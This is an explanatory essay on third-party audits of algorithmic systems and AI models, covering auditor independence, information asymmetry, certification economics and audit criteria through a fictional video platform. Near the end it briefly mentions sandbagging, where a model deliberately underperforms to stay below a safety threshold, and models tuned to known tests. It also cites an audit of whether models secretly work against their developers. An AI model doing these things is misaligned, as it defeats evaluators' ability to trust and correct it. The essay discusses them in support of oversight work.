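# Third-party auditing of algorithmic systems: certification of auditors and information asymmetry

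## What a third-party audit is and who takes part in it

In a third-party audit of an algorithmic system, a body that is neither the firm running the system nor the firm's customer examines the system or the firm against stated criteria. Such systems include the recommenders that order videos and posts on social platforms, the tools employers use to screen job applicants, and the large AI models behind chatbots. The practice comes from older fields, in which accountants audit the books of public companies and accredited laboratories test children's toys. In all these cases, the firm knows things about its product that matter to outsiders but that they cannot easily find out, which economists call information asymmetry. The auditor investigates on the outsiders' behalf and reports what it finds.

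The value of an audit report depends on who did the audit, what they examined, and who set the terms. A reader can't learn this from the word "audit", because companies and researchers use it for quite different things.

### Behaviour compared with criteria

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which draws lessons for AI policy from audits in other industries, describes an audit as a comparison between how a product behaves and the expectations, standards and claims set out for it. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds two conditions: the auditor must be independent of the team that built the system, and the audit must serve accountability, so that its result can inform a judgement with consequences. The paper therefore excludes academic studies that measure bias in a model built only for the experiment, because they don't evaluate anyone's actual product.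 It divides an audit into four stages: choosing which harm to look for, setting the standard, measuring performance, and taking the result to people who can act on it.

Auditors of algorithms often have trouble with the second stage. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, concludes that without commonly agreed standards an audit can provide advice but not assurance. Assurance here is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion is meant to give its readers. For example, an auditor who calls a system "fair" without saying what standard it was measured against is giving only an opinion.

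Recommender systems show how much a comparison of this kind involves. A recommender is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. On a video platform with millions of clips, it typically begins by narrowing the catalogue to some hundreds of candidates, using what the user has watched and what people with similar histories watched next. A model then estimates how likely the user is to finish, like or share each candidate, and combines the estimates into a score, for example w₁ × P(finish) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share). The company chooses the weights. Further rules remove or demote some clips, such as those the company considers unsuitable for minors, and the user sees the highest-ranked clips that remain. Engineers retrain the model on data that includes what the user does next, so the system shapes the behaviour from which it learns. A user who lingers on one weight-loss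 video gets more of them, watches a few, and so supplies more evidence of interest. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes that companies update some models weekly or even daily, and earlier measurements may not hold after retraining.

A fictional video platform, Vidlark, announces that its recommender does not push dieting content to teenagers. Parents and the regulator would like to know whether this is true. Vidlark's engineers have logs of what the system showed to every account, but a parent can look at only one phone. To audit the claim, someone would first have to turn it into a criterion by deciding which accounts count as teenage, which videos count as dieting content, and how much of it counts as pushing. The auditor would then measure what the recommender shows to those accounts, compare the result with the criterion, and report a conclusion.

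### Other ways to examine the same claim

Before launch, Vidlark's own staff might carry out an impact assessment, asking what the recommender could do to teenagers, who else it might affect, and which trade-offs the company is accepting. Raji and colleagues point out that the assessed organisation usually does this work itself, and that the inquiry is broader and more open-ended than an audit. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, likewise class impact assessments as mainly internal tools. The breadth helps because staff may notice a harm for which nobody has written a criterion, but outsiders have only the company's word that the assessment was thorough.

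A model evaluation is narrower. In the vocabulary of Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI models, evaluation covers any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, while verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit can include both. It also requires a qualified examiner, a systematic process and a conclusion on which other people can rely. Someone who runs ten thousand simulated teenage accounts on Vidlark and counts the dieting videos has done an evaluation. To make it part of an audit, an independent examiner would have to check that the simulated accounts resemble real ones, set the count against the criterion, and stand behind the answer. (Usage varies here too. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for a check on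 outcomes after deployment and use "assurance" for a wider review that also covers how people built the system.)

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team looks for vulnerabilities and, unlike a fixed benchmark, can tailor its attempts to the system. On Vidlark, the team would look for a viewing pattern that fills a fourteen-year-old's feed with videos about fasting. Finding none would be much less informative than finding one, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and because results depend on the team's members and instructions. A red team also has no particular reason to measure what an ordinary teenager sees.

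Journalists have done some of the best-known work on algorithms. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* had 100 bots watch TikTok videos to see what the recommender would learn about them and show them. In 2016 ProPublica analysed software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and organisations in the field, counts such investigations as third-party audits. Raji and colleagues, by convention, do not, though they credit journalists, academics and non-profits with exposing serious failures. Reporters choose their own targets and have no obligations to the company, but they cannot require it to hand over log files or respond to them.

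Government inspectors can demand an audit. Britain's competition regulator has legal powers to request data and code and to compel people to attend interviews. Its Australian counterpart inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and revealed that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. An inspector is neither the firm nor its customer, so Raji and colleagues list several inspection programmes under third-party audits. A private auditor, by contrast, can compel a firm to cooperate only if a law or a contract gives it that right.

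### First, second and third parties

Audits are usually classified by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, or someone that party hires, examines the company, typically to check whether it has kept to the contract. For example, a public agency might test facial recognition software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines the company, typically against standards set in advance.

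Sources disagree about what to call the audit when the firm hires that independent body itself. Suppose Vidlark hires a consultancy to audit its dieting claim. Under the convention that Raji and colleagues report, this can count as a third-party audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* classifies it as a second-party audit, because third parties have no contract with the firm they examine. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" of Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Kim and colleagues describe as third-party any assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include assessments by the firm's own employees on other teams.

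The label "third-party audit" can hide limits on an audit's scope and independence, as two audits of hiring software show. HireVue, which sells candidate assessment tools, hired the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors interviewed stakeholders and reviewed documentation for one of HireVue's assessments, but did not independently evaluate its data or models, and readers of the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another screening company, paid academic researchers who examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results. But Pymetrics helped to frame the questions, and several of its employees co-authored the paper. When the company marketed the work as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter.

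Raji and colleagues conclude that if the auditee selects and pays the auditor, decides the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards, a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". This conclusion seems right for Vidlark if the platform picks the consultancy, supplies a folder of documents instead of the logs and reserves the right to approve the final text. The consultancy then adds only its name and perhaps some expertise to what Vidlark already says about itself.

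Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, rank audits by the auditor's independence from the auditee. The ranking runs from self-review, through review by a second team in the same reporting line and then by a separate organisation that the auditee pays, to review by an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. They place most of today's third-party algorithmic audits at the level where the auditee pays. Brundage and colleagues find that developers of the most capable AI models can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on non-public information. In the research literature, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI components work together and found that nearly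 two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one.

### Who wants what from an audit

The auditee is the firm or system being examined. Vidlark wants a credible signal that its product works as advertised, and its managers may also want to find faults before anyone else does. The auditor may be a consultancy, a law firm, a university group or a non-profit. The field was still small in 2022. *Who Audits the Auditors?* lists 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to algorithmic auditing, and only 56 of the 152 who answered its survey had ever taken part in an audit.

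A third-party audit may also involve a certifier, which states in writing that a person, organisation or product meets a standard, and an accreditor, which formally recognises that a certifying or auditing body is competent and impartial. The British regulators found that these roles were largely unfilled for algorithms, and that outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, an auditor could enter the market with no check on quality.

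Regulators want to know whether the firm is obeying the law. They may also require audits, help write the criteria and act on the results. A regulator that relies on private auditors gives up some control, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum acknowledges that this is a weaker form of regulation than audits by the regulator itself. But it lets the regulator cover many more systems than its own staff could.

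The public has the most at stake but usually takes no part in the audit. It includes people who never use the product. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers naturally pay attention to the police officers who use it, although residents of a patrolled neighbourhood may have quite different expectations. In Vidlark's case, the public includes the teenagers who use the product and their parents, who may not.

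### Five features of an audit system

Since the labels are unreliable, Raji and colleagues suggest looking at how an audit system is put together. They compared thirteen American programmes, two first-party, one second-party and ten third-party. The set is deliberately varied and includes yearly audits of company accounts, organic food labels, toy testing, checks on clinical trial data and nursing home inspections. They sorted the differences under five headings.

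An audit's scope covers both how a target is selected and what the auditor checks. Nearly all the programmes have specific standards. The paper calls for the same precision with algorithms, so an auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act rather than whether it is biased. Some programmes audit everyone, while public inspectors with few staff more often respond to complaints or signs of risk. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, but relying on complaints can miss problems in poorer neighbourhoods, where residents are less likely to report problems in their streets.

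The paper assesses independence by looking at who selects the auditor, who pays, and whether auditors must rotate between clients. These arrangements vary widely, and only a minority of programmes require rotation. Access varies much less, since all the programmes give the auditor some access to confidential information, such as by letting them enter the premises or read the accounts. Outside auditors of AI products often have no such access, which the paper describes as the most significant weakness of AI auditing.

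The fourth heading, professional standards, covers training, rules of conduct and accreditation. In the survey, every programme in which the auditee chooses and pays the auditor has accreditation. Other fields seem to have noticed this conflict of interest and added accreditation to offset it, though it may not be enough.

The last stage is action after the audit, such as repairs, disclosure or a repeat audit, and many programmes provide for it. Disclosure can be partial. The American body that oversees the auditors of public companies does not publish a deficiency in an audit firm's work if the firm fixes it within twelve months. Repeat audits can show whether a company has made the changes it promised. Recurring outside tests revealed that Facebook's system was still discriminating in how it delivered job and housing advertisements after the company had said that it would stop.

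The survey has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers a selective set of programmes, all from the United States. It also compares only written rules, so it cannot show that a feature common in other fields works there. And the features may depend on one another. For example, access may matter only when the auditor is also independent, and Vidlark could easily end up with one and not the other. A newspaper using a hundred simulated accounts would be independent but see none of the platform's logs, while a consultancy with access to every log may lack independence because it hopes for next year's contract.

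## What firms know that the public does not

Information asymmetry is the gap between what a firm knows and what outsiders can easily find out. It takes two forms, hidden quality and hidden conduct. Vidlark's product has a hidden quality if its recommender already sends dieting videos to teenagers. Vidlark engages in hidden conduct if it makes its promise in March and then quietly raises the weight on watch time in June, knowing that dieting videos hold attention. The difference matters to an auditor because a single examination can establish quality at a given moment, but the firm can change its conduct the day after the auditor leaves.

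Sometimes the firm doesn't know either. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable AI models can only partly understand and anticipate the risks of what they build, and that the newest systems are the least understood. Requiring such a company to disclose more would not help, and an auditor who read all its files would still have to run new tests. But a firm can usually find out more easily than the public can. If Vidlark has never counted the dieting videos it shows to teenagers, it knows no more about the number than their parents do, but it could count them from its own logs at any time.

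### What platforms and AI developers hold

A platform learns most about its recommender from experiments. It shows one version of the ranking to a random group of users and another to everyone else, then compares what the groups do. It also keeps exposure logs, which record what the system showed each account. AI developers have fewer records of this kind about the public than platforms do, but more about the model itself.

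| What the firm holds | What it could show | What outsiders have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Platform: ranking objectives | Which user actions the ranking rewards, and why managers chose them | General descriptions of the recommender |
| Platform: experiment results | How a change in ranking altered what people watched | Before-and-after comparisons with no control group |
| Platform: exposure logs | What teenagers as a group actually saw | Their own feeds and simulated accounts |
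| Platform: internal research | What staff found out about harm, and when | Surveys, and sometimes a leak |
| AI developer: training data | Whether the model learned from private or dangerous material, or from the test questions | Summaries, and guesses from the model's outputs |
| AI developer: safeguard tests | How hard the testers tried, and what failed | The results the company chose to publish |
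| AI developer: internal use | What staff do with models that the company has not released | Very little |

Brundage and colleagues write that public information about AI models rarely includes exact test conditions or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They expect private information to matter more over time. A developer may use its most dangerous systems only in-house, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, and nobody can learn about those systems by testing the public product.

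Firms have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Exposure logs record what identifiable people watched, and developers withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons because the details could help an attacker. But a firm can give the same reasons for withholding information that is merely embarrassing, and an outsider can't tell when it is doing so.

### The Facebook documents of 2021

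In 2021 the public got a rare look at Facebook's internal research because Frances Haugen, who had worked in the company's civic integrity unit, had secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of it before she left. KQED's *Repeatedly Misled the Public* reports that she filed complaints with federal authorities alleging that the company's own research showed it amplified hate, misinformation and political unrest, and that it hid what it knew. She testified to a US Senate subcommittee that October. Good Morning America's *Key takeaways from Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's Senate testimony* (2021) quotes her allegation that Facebook knew its ranking on Instagram could lead children from healthy recipes to anorexic content very quickly.

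Facebook replied that news coverage had mischaracterised its research. *Whistleblower to Senate*, a news report on the hearing, also quotes a company spokesman who said Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had no direct knowledge of the topic from her job.

The documents Haugen copied are good evidence that Facebook had studied questions of great public interest and kept the results to itself, but weaker evidence of how much harm Instagram did. She chose what to copy, and the company disputed how people read it. Outsiders could not settle the matter without the underlying data, and, as Haugen wrote in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), "only Facebook gets to look under the hood".

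Facebook had already paid for one outside examination by then. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a civil rights audit, led by a former American Civil Liberties Union official, that ended in a scathing 89-page report in July 2020. The audit was not explicitly about algorithms, and the public learned of the Instagram research from a leak a year later.

### How safe products leave a market

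Akerlof, in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), explained why firms with safe products may go out of business rather than take customers from firms with unsafe ones. His example was used cars. Owners know from experience whether their car is a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell.

Suppose that half the products on a market are safe and half are unsafe. A safe product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 20. Buyers know these proportions but can't tell the products apart, so they offer the average value, 70. Makers of safe products would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only unsafe products remain and offer no more than 40. Unsafe products still sell, but buyers and makers together lose the 20 they would have gained from each safe product, which is its value minus its cost.

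With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's own model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality *p*/2, which buyers value at only three-quarters of *p*. So no cars sell at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

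Trade breaks down because sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Akerlof shows that it goes ahead if both sides have the same estimates of quality. In the example with round numbers, if sellers couldn't tell the products apart either, they would expect an average cost of 50 and accept a price of 70. Half the products would still be unsafe, so a busy market is no evidence that anyone has checked them.

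A credible certificate brings safe sellers back to the market. A certified safe product sells for 100, so its maker can pay anything under 20 for certification and still make a profit. The certificate is worth even more to the maker of an unsafe product, who could sell for 100 instead of 40 and gain up to 60. Suppose certification costs 10 and every unsafe seller applies. Safe sellers then need a price of 90 to break even. If the examiner wrongly passes more than one in five of the unsafe sellers, the average certified product is worth less than 90, and safe sellers leave the market again.

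Certification can also waste money. If four-fifths of the products were safe, buyers would offer 88 and every seller would sell without certification. Each seller of a safe product would still pay 10 for a certificate, because it would raise the seller's profit from 8 to 10, but no additional trade would result. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim add that costly certification can cause the market for uncertified goods to collapse. An audit is therefore justified only if it reduces the harm from information asymmetry by more than the audit costs.

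Brundage and colleagues see the conditions for such damage in frontier AI, where careful developers spend more on safety while less careful ones can make similar claims at lower cost. The comparison with used cars is only partly right, because a company that licenses a model can try it out and see how well it writes code. The company can't so easily see how well the model's safeguards hold up against a determined attacker, and careful developers would be at a disadvantage there.

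### When use teaches the buyer nothing

Akerlof mentions other remedies for uncertain quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. Both depend on customers noticing that something went wrong.

Buyers often can't judge the quality of what they buy, even after using it, or can do so only at great expense. Darby and Karni introduced the term credence goods for such purchases in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter explain that economists use the term for two problems. The first is that buyers may not know what they need, as when a car owner can't tell which repair the car needed. The second is that buyers may know what they want but be unable to tell whether they got it, as when a shopper wants tuna from a boat that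 spares dolphins but can't taste how the crew caught it.

People can't judge an algorithmic system from their own results, even after years of use, because they have nothing to compare those results with. A rejected job applicant doesn't know how the screening tool scored other people, or whether a fair tool would have rejected her too. A teenager on Vidlark doesn't know what his feed would look like under a different ranking.

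Experts seem to take advantage of customers in this position. Dulleck and colleagues cite an American government survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations.

### Why firms do not simply disclose

In theory, firms that can prove what they say should disclose what they know voluntarily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument separately in 1981. Suppose four platforms offer services worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to a user. If none of them discloses anything, users value each at the average, 70. The best platform gains by proving that it is worth 100. Users then value the other three at 60, so the platform worth 80 discloses as well. The average of the remaining two is 50, so the platform worth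 60 discloses, and users can infer that the last one is worth 40 even if it discloses nothing. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked reliably, the government would not need to require disclosure.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, many of them strong. Disclosure must cost nothing, quality must lie along a single scale, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from a firm's silence. When disclosure is expensive, only firms above some quality threshold disclose. Firms may also all stay silent if the truth would put buyers off the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

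Buyers are often too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another player or withhold it. The informed players disclosed good news and held back bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, and users of credence goods rarely get any feedback.

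Unraveling also fails when some firms don't know their own quality, because a firm with bad results can stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test. The economist Ronald Dye published this argument in 1985, and Asseyer and Weksler recount it in *Certification Design with Common Values* (2024). A law that requires firms to disclose whatever they find may make this worse, because a firm can comply by not looking. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. The same rule would give Vidlark a reason never to count the dieting videos, unless someone else could order the count.

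### What a certifier chooses to reveal

The unraveling argument assumes that somebody can verify what firms disclose. Usually that is a certifier that needs to earn an income. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Lizzeri showed that in a certain class of markets, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

The four platforms illustrate this if we assume that providing the service costs them nothing. A certifier offers a badge to any service worth at least 40, so all four qualify. Users assume that a platform without a badge is the worst one and value it at 40. A platform with a badge might be any of the four, so users value it at 70. Each platform will therefore pay up to 30 for a badge, even though users learn nothing from it.

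Asseyer and Weksler describe the optimal certificate in Lizzeri's model as completely uninformative. Pollrich and Strausz, in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (2023), quote Lizzeri's more careful wording, that the certifier reveals the minimum needed for efficient trade. That minimum depends on the market. In the earlier example, makers of safe products needed at least 80 and would have left if every product got a badge, because the badge would then be worth only 70. To keep them, the certifier would have to turn away at least half of the unsafe products. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but Dranove and Jin review other models in which competition makes matters worse, because sellers can shop around for a favourable verdict.

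Real certificates are often coarse. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades* (2018), observe that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, award a pass or a fail and usually keep the exact results confidential. They compare the voluntary American label Energy Star, which shows only that a product met a standard, with the mandatory EnergyGuide, which gives the appliance's energy use and expected running cost. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), conclude that pass/fail tests will probably dominate when sellers choose what to reveal, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard.

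A coarse certificate can inform the public better than a precise one if many more firms apply for it. Asseyer and Weksler note that 96% of dishwashers sold in the United States carry the Energy Star label, while only about half of American municipal bonds have credit ratings, which are much more detailed. But when the law makes platform audits compulsory, low take-up is no longer a reason for coarse results. A report that gives only the result "compliant" would probably suit both a profit-seeking auditor and a nervous client, so legislators who want the public to see measurements will have to require them.

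### From asymmetry to audits

The general case for third-party audits combines these points into an argument with six premises:

1. The firm holds facts that bear on harm to other people.
2. Those people cannot find out the facts for themselves at a reasonable cost.
3. The firm will not reliably publish the facts, or outsiders have no good reason to believe what it publishes.
4. An examiner independent of the firm can obtain the facts, judge them competently and report them honestly.
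5. Someone who receives the report can act on it.
6. No other arrangement would do the same work better or more cheaply.

The inventory and the Facebook documents support the claims about what firms hold and what outsiders can't see. The cases where unraveling fails support the claim about disclosure, but less firmly for firms whose customers are experts who know how to interpret silence.

The premise about the examiner is much less secure. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier never lies but tells the public almost nothing. The German Marshall Fund describes an outside assessment of Google's privacy programme that suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, courts ruled against Google in several cases, some of which suggested that it had broken wiretapping law. Assessments of this kind, which American regulators require in settlements, check a company against its own goals. A bad audit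 can be worse than none, because the firm can cite it to answer its critics.

Readers also may not act on the information. Dranove and Jin report that most consumers don't know that hospital report cards exist. Facebook's civil rights auditors could not enforce their recommendations, and the company's chief operating officer said that it would not make every change they called for.

### Transparency, liability and state inspection

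The last premise depends on the alternatives, and the simplest is to make firms publish more. Haugen asked for something close to this when she called for full access to data for research that Facebook did not direct. Platforms have published transparency reports since Google started the practice in 2010. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) finds that after more than a decade outsiders still could not authenticate the voluntary reports, which lacked standard metrics and often presented favourable statistics without context. The German Marshall Fund notes that publishing the code wouldn't help much either, because it is hard to show how a trained model turns what it has learned into predictions. Publication works best for facts that are simple, harmless to release and easy to check. For other facts, an auditor has to verify the published figures or examine the confidential ones.

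Liability is a more serious alternative. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even when no one is monitoring the firm. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each customer had a problem that needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller knew which. The researchers tested all sixteen combinations of four conditions: whether sellers had to provide a sufficient treatment (liability), whether customers could see which treatment they had received (verifiability), whether customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether sellers competed. In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough for an efficient market, but in the experiment liability made a crucial difference and verifiability made little or none. Competition lowered prices, but without liability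 sellers still frequently provided insufficient treatment.

This result is weaker evidence against audits than it first appears. Audits also work by making things visible, but a competent auditor could tell customers whether they received the treatment they needed, while customers in the experiment learned only which treatment they had received. The experiment also enforced liability automatically, by preventing sellers under that rule from providing an insufficient treatment. In a real court, a family suing Vidlark would have to prove what the recommender showed their daughter and that it contributed to her illness, and Vidlark holds most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues add that standards of care for deploying frontier AI are still unsettled, and that an audit could document whether a company took reasonable precautions. Liability and audits therefore look more like complements,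 since an audit gives the court evidence and the prospect of damages gives the firm a reason to fix what the auditor finds.

State inspection satisfies most premises of the argument from information asymmetry at least as well as private auditing does, because inspectors have legal powers and do not depend on clients for business. Brundage and colleagues prefer a mainly private system because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, staff and agility. Yet some of their best evidence that outside testing works comes from government bodies. The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. The argument supports any competent outside examiner, so the choice between a public inspector and a private auditor depends on whether the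 state can hire enough good people and on who pays the private auditor.

### People who are not buyers

The market models leave out anyone who is neither buyer nor seller. Suppose each unsafe product in the earlier example, worth 40 to its buyer and costing 20 to make, also does 30 worth of harm to a bystander. The buyer and seller gain 20 between them from each sale, but society is 10 worse off. A perfectly accurate certificate would not prevent this harm, because a fully informed buyer would still buy the product.

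Many algorithmic systems can harm people who are not their customers. Employers buy hiring tools, but applicants suffer from the errors. If advertisers pay for Vidlark, the teenagers who use it are not its customers in the ordinary sense. The victim of a cyberattack planned with the help of an AI model may never have heard of the company that trained it.

Informing buyers isn't enough for harms like these. Dranove and Jin describe how the audience for disclosure in the United States has shifted from officials who could fine or close a business to consumers who could buy elsewhere. An audit of harm to bystanders still needs to reach a regulator or court with the power to act on it. Bystanders also need some say in the criteria, because the firm and its customers have no reason to count the 30 if they alone decide what is safe.

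## What an audit measures and how much its conclusion means

Whoever writes the criteria decides which question the auditor answers. An auditor of Vidlark could ask whether the company followed its own policy on dieting videos, whether it met a rule that someone else set, or whether the policy is good enough to protect teenagers. The first two questions concern compliance, and the third concerns adequacy. A reader who sees only the word "passed" may assume the auditor asked all three.

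Suppose Vidlark's policy caps dieting videos at 5% of what its recommender shows to users under 18, and defines a dieting video as one that names a diet or a weight-loss product. The auditor checks the logs, finds 4%, and confirms that Vidlark followed its policy. Suppose the law also requires platforms to assess the risks to minors every year. Vidlark has done so, and it passes that check too. But the same feeds are full of clips in which thin people show off their bodies and mock fat people without naming a diet. If those clips harm teenagers as much as dieting videos do, the policy is inadequate even though Vidlark follows it.

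Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* carries a Reuters report on an internal study by Meta, Instagram's owner. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year and sampled what they saw on Instagram over three months. Content the researchers called "eating disorder adjacent" made up 10.5% of what was shown to the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3% for the others. Instagram's rules did not ban this material, so an auditor who checked only whether the company enforced its rules would have found no violation in it.

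The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell cause from effect, since unhappy teenagers may have sought the material out. This difficulty often arises in judging whether a standard is adequate. Exposure logs can show whether Vidlark kept to 5%, but not whether 5% is safe. To judge that, an auditor needs evidence about harm, or someone has to decide how much caution is reasonable without it.

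A company that sets its own criteria can lower them. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an outside review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. An auditor who checks each company against its current policy would not count the retreat as a fault.

Sometimes the law requires a company to follow its own policy. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. The alleged lapse may have broken California law. Such a law makes a company's promises enforceable but doesn't ensure that they are adequate, and it gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

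### Scope and materiality

An auditor can be right about everything in the audit's scope and still mislead readers about the firm. Brundage and colleagues call treating a part, or a simplified version, as if it were the whole an abstraction error. Vidlark might offer the auditor its main feed, which it has cleaned up, and leave out search suggestions and notifications. Or the auditor might test a copy of the recommender with a stricter filter than the live app's.

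Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. An AI model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that lets it use tools over many steps. Davis and colleagues compare this with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes partly to integration failures, in which engineers changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review and pilots were not trained to counter the resulting errors. Aviation has dedicated audits for such problems, but AI mostly does not. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the full system.

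Firms and auditors may disagree about an audit's scope even after agreeing to work together. OpenAI invited Apollo Research to test whether its models secretly work against their developers. In December 2026, Apollo's Alex Meinke complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

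Accountants have rules for narrow assignments. Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, an accountant who reports on a firm's successful environmental programmes should consider whether the firm has more significant programmes with worse results that it is leaving out. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.)

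Within the audit's scope, the auditor must decide which faults are material. The IAASB counts a misstatement as material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions of the report's intended users. Materiality therefore depends heavily on who those users are. If Vidlark reports 4% and the true figure is 4.3%, an advertiser won't care, but a parent might care a great deal if the difference comes from a few hundred children whose feeds contain little else.

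Materiality is a matter of judgement. When a firm has complied with nine provisions of a law and broken a tenth, the IAASB leaves the auditor to decide whether the firm complied overall, considering how important the tenth provision is and how it relates to the rest. Several small faults can together be material. But the auditor considers materiality only for the part of the business that the report covers, so a serious problem elsewhere doesn't change the conclusion.

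### Whether the metric captures the harm

A metric has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and ecological validity if the test conditions resemble real use. Vidlark's 5% cap has weak construct validity because it applies to an average. If each teenager in the Instagram study saw the same amount of content, the overall share of eating-disorder-adjacent material was about 4.7%. Instagram would have met a 5% cap even though nearly a fifth of the teenagers, the ones who felt worst about their bodies, saw more than twice that share.

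The tools used to measure content may also be inaccurate. Meta had built its screening tools to catch violations of its rules, and the study found that they missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. With the same miss rate, a feed with 10.5% of such content would appear to contain less than 0.2%. An auditor who relied on the platform's own labels would repeat this error. More log files wouldn't help, so someone would have to watch a sample of the videos.

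Audits that use simulated accounts have a problem with ecological validity because the accounts can behave differently from real users. A bot that watches every clip for ten seconds cannot show what the recommender serves to a girl who watches weight-loss videos to the end.

Firms can also learn to do well on a metric without reducing the harm. Brundage and colleagues warn of AI models that developers have fitted to known tests, and of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to stay below a safety threshold. They recommend that auditors choose their own metrics, keep the test questions private, and write down the criteria for success before testing. The last step stops an auditor or client from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results.

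### Precise criteria and box-ticking

Critics of fixed criteria object that firms will do only what the checklist requires. Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, describes how Instagram had blocked certain search terms to keep teenagers away from content about eating disorders, but Reuters found the content by searching for simple variations of those terms. Instagram would have passed an audit if the criterion had been "the platform blocks the listed terms".

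The usual objection to a vague criterion is that nobody can enforce it. If Vidlark must "take teenagers' wellbeing seriously", two competent auditors could disagree about the same logs, and Vidlark could hire the more lenient one. The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. It requires criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results.

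The reply is convincing up to a point, but the search-term example fails the IAASB's own test of completeness. Its criterion specified search terms when it should have specified an outcome. A better criterion would require, for example, that no more than one in a hundred searches by teenage test accounts return banned content, and would let the auditor choose the searches. Vidlark would then know the standard without knowing which searches the auditor would run. The IAASB also warns accountants that discussing the details of their procedures with the client can make the procedures too predictable.

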